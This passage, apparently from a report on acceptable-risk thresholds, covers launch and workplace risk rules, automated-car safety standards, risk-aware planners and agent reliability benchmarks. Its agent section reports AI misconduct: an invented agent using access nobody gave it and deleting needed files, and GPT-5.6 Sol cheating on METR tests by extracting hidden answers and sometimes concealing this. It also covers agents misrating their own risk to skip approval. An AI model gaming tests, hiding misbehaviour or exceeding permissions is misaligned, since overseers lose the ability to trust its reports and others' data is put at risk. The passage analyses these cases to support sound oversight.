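The first launch poses little risk to any one person in the city, but so many people are exposed that the expected casualties are twice what the rule allows. The second launch has an eighth of the expected casualties, so a planner that minimised the total would choose it. The rule forbids that launch because five people would bear all the risk. If everyone's risk is equal, the individual limit is stricter for groups of fewer than 100 people, and the collective limit is stricter for larger groups.

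The rule has a further test for rare disasters. Suppose a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that would injure or kill 50 people in a crowd of 50,000. The expected number of casualties is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and each person's risk is 10⁻⁹, so the launch meets both limits. But if the expected number of casualties given that a failure occurs is above 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable type of failure, the operator also needs a way to abort the flight or enough demonstrated reliability to satisfy the regulator. This test doesn't depend on the probability of the failure, so it still protects the crowd if the one-in-a-million estimate is badly wrong.

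An abort can also do harm by dropping debris on people whom the rocket would have passed over safely. The Code of Federal Regulations therefore requires the operator to design abort limits that avoid raising the collective risk above the risk of continuing the flight. In a report the FAA has published, a rulemaking committee recommends reviewing the risk criteria and redefining this protection against high-consequence events, so the rule may change.

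These limits apply to each launch separately. A site with 100 launches a year could expose the same neighbour to a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death or serious injury without breaking the individual limit.

### Tolerable risks and the duty to reduce them

HSE treats an individual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year as unacceptable for nearly all workers. For members of the public who have to bear a risk for the sake of society as a whole, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. A risk below 1 in a million per year is "broadly acceptable". Between that level and the relevant limit, a risk is tolerable if the people responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

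HSE says the framework combines three approaches. For the highest risks, equity requires a minimum level of protection for everyone, almost regardless of the benefits. Costs and benefits matter more at lower risks, and good technical practice matters at every level. HSE combines the approaches because each has faults when used alone. For example, a pure cost-benefit rule doesn't limit the risk one person may have to bear, and strict equity can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.

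The figures are guidelines and rarely decide a case, because most British industries do far better. They date from 2001 or earlier, but HSE says in its current account of its approach that it still relies on the framework and hasn't changed its principles. HSE uses the framework for its own decisions and doesn't issue it as guidance for companies.

The same 0.02 expected deaths a year could fall in any of the three regions:

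| People who share the risk | Risk of death per person per year | Region |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 7,500 | Unacceptable |
| 400 | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if kept as low as reasonably practicable |
| 40,000 | 1 in 2 million | Broadly acceptable |

A company could therefore move from the top row to the bottom one by rotating its flights over many villages, which would be fairer but wouldn't prevent any deaths.

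In the middle region, the company has to justify not taking the detour. Under the test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the owner must reduce the risk unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. HSE gives no formula for how much more, but the greater the risk, the more an owner can be required to spend relative to the benefit. The detour around the village costs five times its estimated value, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But each villager's risk is half of the upper limit, so an inspector applying HSE's test might well require it. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on these judgments but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

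A planner with a chance constraint can stop improving a plan's safety once the plan meets its failure limit, but an operator under HSE's test must still ask whether using a little more fuel would make the plan much safer. The simulated cargo craft that saved 11.9 kg of fuel by taking thousands of times more risk met its chance constraints. If a similar plan put outsiders at risk, its operator would struggle to show that the fuel saving justified the added risk.

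A limit on each person's risk can still allow a large total risk. At SORA's limit, the earlier fleet of 500 drones causes 0.75 expected deaths a year. If a city of a million people shares that risk equally, each person's annual risk is below one in a million, which is broadly acceptable under HSE's individual guideline. Yet the fleet is more likely than not to kill someone in any given year. HSE recognises that the total can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low, but its numerical limit for society covers accidents that kill 50 or more people at major industrial sites, so it wouldn't apply to a fleet that kills people one at a time.

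An average risk can also hide much higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s, the British public's risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million per year, but some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants at much greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement even though the average risk was below its lowest guideline.

### How safe must an automated car be?

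A car puts passengers and outsiders at risk together, and regulators have considered at least three standards for it.

The simplest is that automated cars should be safer than human drivers on balance. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, because it prevented deaths during the wait and the cars continued to improve. The standard ignores who benefits, however. Here is an invented case:

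| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 70 | 20 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrians and cyclists become a third more likely to die. This would be unacceptable under Hansson's criterion unless those groups gained something else in exchange. A regulator can prevent this outcome by requiring an improvement for each group of road users.

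A numerical target avoids having to choose a human benchmark for each comparison. EU Regulation 2022/1426 (EUR-Lex), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation in a footnote. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation on 3 March 2026, with changes that include the manufacturer's responsibility for safety management at its suppliers and service providers.

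At an average of 25 miles per hour, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate of 1.09 used earlier. At 60 miles per hour it would be 0.17, so an hourly limit is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to be 95% confident of meeting the target, which would take 1,000 vehicles running day and night more than three years. And because the limit counts all deaths together, a car can meet it, like the first standard, by protecting passengers very well and pedestrians badly.

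The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a different part of the draft regulation, which allowed manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles. ETSC wanted public authorities to set them. Who sets the criteria matters more for outsiders than for buyers, because buyers can choose another car.

The third standard compares the system's conduct with that of a good human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for at least the level of safety of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a similar standard, based on a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to assess a car that cuts in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The system should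 avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

The EU regulation also sets detailed duties of this kind. When driving at up to 60 km/h in towns and on rural roads, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. When the car turns into traffic that has priority, the other drivers shouldn't have to brake.

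Such duties protect each person in each encounter, and engineers can test them without waiting for millions of hours of driving. But the tests cover only the scenarios on a list. A car might pass every one and still mistake a cyclist for a road sign once in 10,000 trips. Careful human drivers provide no benchmark for that kind of error. Death statistics would eventually reveal it, so the conduct standard needs a numerical one alongside it.

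### A planner that counts everyone's risk

A planner can apply some of these ideas to each manoeuvre. Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne (2019), in *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a planner that keeps a car's collision risk below a threshold set by policymakers. The threshold does not determine how to distribute the risk below it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, addressed both the threshold and the distribution.

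At each time step, their planner generates many possible trajectories and calculates a risk for every road user on each one:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision, based on a neural network's predictions of where other people will go. H is the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates H from the masses and speeds of the two colliding parties, the angle of impact and the area hit, using a model based on American crash records. It treats people outside vehicles separately because they have no protection, and it ignores age, sex and other personal traits.

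Pedestrians are harmed most in a collision with a car because their speed changes most. In the harm model, each party's change in speed is proportional to the other's share of the total mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 36 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by 34.3 km/h and the car's by 1.7 km/h. A planner that counted only its passengers' risk would therefore give this collision very little weight.

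The planner then discards every trajectory that gives any road user more than a maximum acceptable risk, provided another option remains. Among the rest, it minimises a cost that combines risk with travel time and comfort. The risk part has four components:

- the average risk over all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
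- a discount for the risk of people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

The discount is never complete, so a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally still counts.

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches. The risks below are invented and are in units of 1 in 10,000. The cap is 10 in the same units.

| | Pass close | Pass wide | Stay behind |
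|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Automated car | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Approaching car | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Average risk | 4.67 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| Average difference | 7.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Passing close has a lower average risk than passing wide, but it exceeds the cap on the cyclist's risk, so the planner rejects it. Staying behind has the lowest risk but is slower, so the choice between staying behind and passing wide depends on the weight given to travel time.

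The component for differences can make a situation score better when some people are put at greater risk and nobody is made safer. If the risk to both cars in the first column rose from 1 to 12, the average difference would fall from 7.33 to 0, and the average risk would rise by the same amount, from 4.67 to 12. With equal weights on these two components, the changes would cancel out. With a larger weight on equality, the more dangerous situation would score better on the two combined. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The component for the worst harm might prevent it in practice, and a designer can keep the weight on equality below the weight on average risk.

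Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and published the code. They report that favouring a car's own passengers can leave road users who are more vulnerable at higher risk. They see this as a commercial danger, because people prefer to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the risk to others. The simulations can compare ways of distributing risk, but they don't show how often a real car would hurt anyone.

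The cap is also weaker than it looks. When several moments on a trajectory carry a risk of hitting the same person, the planner uses only the largest. If the risk is 0.1% at one moment and 0.1% at the next, with the same harm at each, the planner uses 0.1%, although the total could be as high as 0.2%. Unlike Boole's sum, which can overstate the total risk, this rule can understate it. If no trajectory meets the cap, the car takes one that exceeds it, which is unavoidable when the car is already moving.

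The cap applies to one planned manoeuvre, but a pedestrian may meet many cars. If a person had 20 encounters a day and every one reached the limit, the limit would have to be about 1.4 in 100 million per encounter to keep their annual risk below 1 in 10,000. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the current safety of human driving as a first indication of the right value, but expect the public to demand much greater safety.

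*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) criticises planners that define risk as harm to the automated vehicle. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users when it minimises risk.

### What people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the economic benefits of activities such as flying, hunting and using electric power. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times as high when they chose the activity as when they didn't. If that ratio were a moral rule, a company that accepted a 1% risk for itself could impose only a 1 in 100,000 risk on outsiders.

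People who live beside a power station or a busy road may have had no say in the risk and no money to move, so their staying isn't good evidence that they accept it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants thought most current risks were too high. Their judgments of current risk had little relation to their judgments of benefit, but they would allow higher risks from more beneficial activities. The sample was small and far from typical of the public, so the direction of the results is more useful than the values.

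Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) applied the method to cars in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* They asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be accepted as often. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one. Waymo's reported 85% reduction in serious crashes makes its cars six to seven times as safe by that measure, which meets the four-to-five-times standard but is far short of a hundredfold reduction.

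Part of the demand may come from people's opinion of their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), also titled *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. The studies found that people distrust algorithms and think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. The level of safety they required might be unrealistically high. If regulators adopted it, the delay in introducing automated cars could lead to deaths, including those of pedestrians who would have been safer with the cars on the road.

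More recent polls mostly measure willingness to ride. In a 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about 60% said they were afraid to ride in one. Passengers can decline the ride, and their willingness to take it doesn't show that people outside the car consent to the risk. Even a survey of pedestrians couldn't establish that consent, because a majority that accepts a risk can't accept it on behalf of the few who bear most of it.

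## What success rate should a language-model agent reach before it acts?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions and other software carries them out, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Developers often report how well an agent works as a success rate on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. An operator might be tempted to let the agent act once that rate reaches 95%. Two invented agents that tidy a company's file storage show the trouble with this:

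| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes within its permissions | 80% | 94% |
| Finishes, but uses access nobody gave it | 0% | 2% |
| Leaves the job unfinished | 20% | 3.5% |
| Deletes files the company needed | 0% | 0.5% |
| Success rate on the benchmark | 80% | 96% |
| Chance of harm | 0% | 2.5% |

This benchmark only checks whether the files end up in the right folders, so it counts B's unauthorised access as a success. A 95% threshold lets B run and excludes A, even though A's worst failure is leaving work for someone else. The operator needs separate limits for unfinished work, lost data and unauthorised access, just as the air-taxi planner had separate limits for missing the sights and entering a no-fly zone.

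Benchmarks usually don't supply the figures needed to set a minimum success rate. METR, a research organisation, runs one of the best-known tests of agents. Each model typically makes eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail (METR, 2026). An agent that gave up would therefore get the same score as one that wiped the disk.

### What reliability costs

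METR converts a model's passes and fails on tasks into a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it is expected to complete four times in five. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so it measures difficulty. The agent is usually several times faster. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes.

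To get these numbers, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate p:

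tₚ = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

Horizons of 16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes imply that β is about 0.84. The lower four rows of the table extend that curve, purely as an illustration:

| Required success rate | Length of task | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours or more | METR |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 71 minutes | Extended curve |
| 95% | 29 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | 4 minutes | Extended curve |
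| 99.9% | 16 seconds | Extended curve |

On this curve, an operator who wants a 99% success rate instead of 50% has to give the agent tasks about 230 times shorter.

The lower rows are extrapolations and shouldn't be used as measurements. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, but the extrapolation treats the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours. If it were 30 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the formula would give one minute at 99% instead of four, so a better result on long tasks would lower the estimate of reliability on short ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which would raise the 99% figure to 10 minutes.

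The shape of the curve matters even more. A logistic curve predicts that a model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. METR therefore tried several other shapes, including a Cauchy curve, which allows many more failures on easy tasks. A Cauchy curve through the same two points would put the 95% horizon at 31 seconds instead of 29 minutes. Another alternative caps success at 99.5% however short the task is, so no task is short enough to meet a 99.9% threshold.

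### Why there is no 99% horizon

In a post on the limits of the method, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and the result is hard to check. It also says that existing benchmarks can't be used to measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR's whole suite contains. Similarly, an operator needs 299 trials without a failure to support a 99% success rate with 95% confidence.

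The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects the true horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. That would help an operator forecast improvement, but not set a threshold today.

Even the 50% horizons are imprecise when they are long. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and had estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder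 to measure AI performance*.

In November, METR followed its May figures with new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

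### Benchmarks and real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained programming problems that software can grade. Agents can do far worse on other kinds of tasks. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. An operator therefore can't learn much from an agent's programming score about how reliably it will use a booking website.

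OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without help. They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

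Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is loose because the companies' data are self-reported, the benchmark-based estimates come from a general capability index, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. But even if he is wrong by a factor of five, an operator who chose tasks using the benchmark-based estimates would get many more failures than expected.

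These figures don't separate harmless failures from harmful ones either. When a researcher steps in to finish a piece of code, the task no longer counts as unassisted, even though the only harm may have been a delay.

### When cheating counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

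| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the results differ by a factor of more than 20. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement of what the model can do.

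The top row is the most relevant to an operator deciding whether to let the agent act, because an agent that gets the right result by exceeding its permissions has broken a rule that may protect someone else's data. Even that row understates the concern, since cheating counts the same as an honest failure. The operator would want a separate rate for rule-breaking, with a much stricter limit.

### The same task eight times

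An average success rate of 50% can describe an agent that is unpredictable on every task, or one that always completes half of its tasks and always fails the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these two cases. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

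The table compares that pattern with the results of an agent that has a 50% chance of passing each run of every task. It assumes that GPT-5 passed half of its runs on the tasks with mixed results.

| | 50% on every task | GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| A second run succeeds, if the first did | 50% | 83% |
| All eight runs succeed | 0.4% | 33.5% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds | 99.6% | 66.5% |

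With GPT-5's pattern, an agent that has completed a particular job once will probably complete it again, so an operator with a routine job can test the agent on that job and ignore its average success rate. But retrying helps less, because the agent fails a third of the tasks however often it tries them.

An agent that passes every run has still been tested only a handful of times. If it passes eight out of eight, its failure rate could be as high as 31%, by the same 95% bound. The result also applies only to the model version tested. On one of the AI research tasks in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 passed a quarter of its runs, while its successor passed all of them. A later change could lower a score just as sharply, so the operator has to repeat the test after each update.

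### Can an agent tell when it will fail?

If GPT-5 could identify in advance the third of tasks that it always completes, it could attempt only those and almost never fail, despite its 50% average. If it could identify only the third that it always fails, declining those tasks would raise its success rate on the tasks it attempts from 50% to 75%. But if it estimated a 90% chance of success on every remaining task, an operator with an 85% threshold would wrongly let it go ahead.

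As with the damaged robots, an estimate can help sort tasks but still be too inaccurate to compare with a threshold. KnowNo, the robot system that asks for help, therefore sets its cut-off using cases with known answers. Another approach, introspective planning, prompts the model to assess its own uncertainty and then choose between acting and asking.

*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) tests a related idea on a simulated home robot. Before the robot plans, a separate language-model agent reads the instruction and a summary of the map, then scores three problems from 0 to 1. The first is ambiguity, as in "go to the chair" when there are several. The second is what the paper calls hallucination, where the instruction mentions something that isn't in the home, such as a piano. The third is conflict, as when someone asks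 for the refrigerator in the bedroom. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a decision to execute, ask or refuse.

The researchers gave this system and several simpler planners 206 instructions, using the same language model wherever a planner needed one. The correct response was to carry out 95 of them and to question or refuse the other 111. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

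| Result | Simple planner | Planner with map tools | Planner with risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instruction, correct plan | 82 | 74 | 57 |
| Valid instruction, wrong plan | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Valid instruction, not executed | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| Faulty instruction, right response | 85 | 87 | 98 |
| Faulty instruction, wrong response | 26 | 24 | 13 |

The risk scores halved the number of wrong responses to faulty instructions. Sobczak and colleagues attribute the system's weaker planning to its tendency to hold back more often. That explains the 20 valid instructions it didn't execute, but not the 18 it approved and then planned wrongly. It correctly planned 76% of the valid instructions it approved, compared with 91% for the simple planner. A good score for an instruction therefore did not reliably indicate that the plan would succeed.

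The simple planner scores slightly higher on decision accuracy, the study's overall measure, at 85.0% against 84.0% with risk scores. This measure treats a needless question and a trip to the wrong room as equally bad. The risk scores do better if a wrong response to a faulty instruction is at least 1.15 times as bad as holding back on a valid one, but this comparison leaves out the extra wrong plans.

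An agent's report of what it did also needs checking. TechRadar notes that work OpenAI's agents had apparently completed could contain mistakes that people then had to correct. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. An operator recording an agent's successes should take the outcomes from tests or people, never from the agent's own account.

### Where the cut-offs come from

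The rules in the robot study work in this order:

1. Refuse if the hallucination score is above 0.80 or the conflict score is above 0.85.
2. Ask if the ambiguity score is above 0.40.
3. Otherwise, calculate R = 0.3 × ambiguity + 0.4 × hallucination + 0.3 × conflict. Execute if R is at most 0.30, ask if it is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuse if it is higher.

Sobczak and colleagues chose the weights by experiment on a small set of separate examples. They weight hallucination most heavily because a robot sent to an object that isn't there can't recover without making a new plan. They call the cut-offs defaults that users can adjust, and give no derivation for them.

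Simple arithmetic suggests the values need more work. An instruction with a conflict score of 0.85 and zeros elsewhere has an R of 0.255, so the robot goes ahead. At a conflict score of 0.86 it refuses, and there is no score in between at which it asks. The final cut-off of 0.70 never has an effect, because an instruction that gets past the first two rules can have an R of at most 0.695.

The scores are not probabilities of failure, and they don't measure how bad a failure would be. The study deliberately concerns misunderstood instructions and leaves out physical danger, so the robot would treat "go to the chair" the same way whether it was carrying a cushion or a pan of boiling water.

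Microsoft's published advice for software agents starts from the consequences. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries* sorts actions by their impact and by how easily someone can reverse them:

| Risk | Examples | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Editing documentation, formatting | Nothing |
| Medium | Updating software libraries | Automatic checks on a proposed change |
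| High | Changing infrastructure | Explicit approval and stronger checks |
| Critical | Releasing to live systems, reading their passwords | Approval by named reviewers, with a record for auditors |

Microsoft's scheme has no separate category for refusal, but an operator can get the same effect by withholding the tool that an action needs. The scheme has no numerical cut-offs. Its stated principle is that full automation is suitable only when someone can undo a failure.

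In Microsoft's example, the agent rates the risk of its own plan, and the software runs the plan at once if the rating is "low". An agent that underestimates the danger would therefore skip the approval. Microsoft also advises treating any change to certain folders as high risk by default, which is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

### Putting numbers on act, ask and refuse

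The earlier formula for asking a person can supply the missing numbers. If a reviewer would catch every bad plan, the agent should act alone only when

(1 − p) × L < cost of asking

Suppose asking costs $5 of someone's time. The losses here are invented:

| Action | Loss if it goes wrong | Failure limit for acting alone | Flawless trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a document, with the old version saved | $10 | 50% | 5 |
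| Update a library in a test copy of the software | $500 | 1% | 299 |
| Delete customer records with no backup | $500,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Almost any working agent meets the first limit. The last is so strict that no operator is likely to gather the evidence for it, and the agent would have to repeat the whole test after an update. This is a good reason to always require a person's approval for irreversible and costly actions, whatever the agent's reported success rate. Numerical thresholds are most useful for actions with limits between these two, where a few hundred test runs can show whether the agent meets the threshold.

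Making an action reversible can help more than improving the agent. Suppose the company backs up the customer records, restoring them costs $100, and someone notices 99 out of 100 wrong deletions in time. The average loss per wrong deletion falls from $500,000 to about $5,100, and the acceptable failure rate rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't access, or one mistake could delete both copies.

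Some actions cannot be undone even though they change no data. If an agent reads a confidential file and passes it to an outsider, the file stays intact, but nobody can take the information back. Microsoft partly accounts for this by putting access to the passwords of live systems in its highest category, while letting agents inspect ordinary code by default.

The agent should drop plans too poor to be worth asking about, and it should also refuse when the person it would ask has no authority to approve the action. A manager can approve deleting the company's own files but can't authorize an agent to enter another company's system, even if the agent would succeed 99.9% of the time.

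The limits also have to account for volume, because an agent that takes thousands of actions a day will quickly use up a small failure limit. Microsoft recommends that teams begin with strict controls and relax them as the agent proves reliable. In its example, the agent first only proposes changes, then merges low-risk ones after automatic checks, then releases software to a test system, and finally releases it to live systems with approval. Microsoft doesn't specify how many successes an agent needs before each step. If a step requires 95% reliability, 59 proposals in a row that reviewers accept without correction would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent meets that requirement, provided the later work resembles those 59.

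## Who sets the threshold in practice?

Choosing a threshold is one of five decisions that people often run together:

1. What counts as failure?
2. How likely is it?
3. How much of that risk is acceptable?
4. How should the plan's parts share the acceptable risk?
5. Should the system go ahead?

The peer reviewers who approved the Mars rovers' thresholds decided only how much risk was acceptable. The mission team had defined what counted as a landing within limits and estimated its probability, and managers still decided whether to make each correction. The table shows who usually makes each decision in four settings.

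| Decision | Research planner | NASA mission | US military programme | High-risk system under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define failure | Designer decides what the software can express, operator fills it in | Project and the organisation that gave it the work | The safety standard's severity classes | Designer, covering health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Estimate its probability | Software, using the designer's model | Project's analysts | Lead systems engineer | Designer, partly by testing |
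| Set the limit | Operator | Senior officials set the general attitude to risk, managers write the criteria | No single limit, but larger risks need more senior approval | Designer |
| Divide it among parts | Software | Managers, through requirements for each team | Left to the programme | Designer |
| Approve execution | Operator, or the software if a plan meets the limit | One accountable manager, with a technical specialist's agreement | An official whose rank depends on the risk | Operator, within the designer's instructions |

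### How designers shape the operator's choice

In planning research, the operator usually states the acceptable risk and the software divides it among the plan's steps, as in p-Sulu. This makes sense because the operator can judge a mission's value but can't choose safety margins for hundreds of steps. In the published tests, though, the researchers chose the limits, so the tests don't show what real operators would choose.

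Designers also influence the result before an operator enters anything. Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, demonstrated a small humanoid robot that can state its chance of completing a task before it starts. If the robot has a stored success probability for an action, it uses that. Otherwise, it multiplies the probabilities of the action's steps, and it assumes 50% for any basic movement it has never tried. One of its actions is a dance with seven steps. If all seven were untried basic movements, the designer's assumption would settle the answer:

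| Assumed success of an untried movement | Estimated success of the dance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% |

An operator with a 90% threshold would refuse the dance in the first two rows and allow it in the last two, although the robot's ability and experience are the same in all four.

The threshold may also have a default, and people tend to keep defaults. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 82% stayed donors when that was the default, but only 42% chose to be donors when they had to opt in. An engineer configuring a robot may think harder about the setting than someone answering a survey, but may also assume the designer had good reasons for the default.

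Operators are also limited to the settings the designer provides. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) note that the acceptable risk of failure may differ between space missions, and suggest offering operators several modes with different safety buffers. Suppose a designer offers three modes, with failure limits of 10%, 5% and 1%. For an operator whose break-even limit is 0.1%, even the most cautious mode has a limit ten times too high.

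The definition of failure can matter more than the threshold. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips. It arrives on time on 930, arrives late on 40, stops safely and waits for help on 25, and hits something on 5.

| What the designer counts as failure | Success rate | Allowed at a 95% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Not arriving on time | 93% | No |
| Not arriving | 97% | Yes |
| Hitting something | 99.5% | Yes |

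An operator who sees only "95%" in a settings menu can't tell which of these rules it applies to.

Software could instead infer the operator's tolerance for risk from past choices. Vilisov (2017), in *Risk Proneness Estimation Method Developed in Relation to the Decision Taker*, imagines an operator at a chemical accident who must decide, after each survey of the site, whether to send in a working robot. He scores each strategy as

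λ × worst payoff + (1 − λ) × best payoff

λ ranges from 0 for extreme optimism to 1 for extreme caution. Vilisov simulated an operator with λ = 0.7, and his method inferred from the operator's choices that λ was between 0.5 and 0.7. But he tested λ only in steps of 0.1, and with his payoffs the same choices fit any λ between 0.4 and 0.8. The formula also ignores how likely each payoff is, so λ can't be converted into a failure limit. Finally, the method assumes that the observed decisions were good, so if an operator took risks out of ignorance, the robot would take similar risks.

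### Military approval by level of risk

The US military has no single failure limit for safety. Its standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts each hazard into a risk level with the matrix described earlier. The current version includes a change dated 27 September 2023, and a standards catalogue lists it as active under the title U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The standard leaves the choice of approving officials to separate instructions. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) names them:

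| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's top acquisition executive, or the department's | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or low | The programme manager | No |

Someone at the right level of authority must accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. The users' representative speaks for the units that will use the system, not for people who live near a test range.

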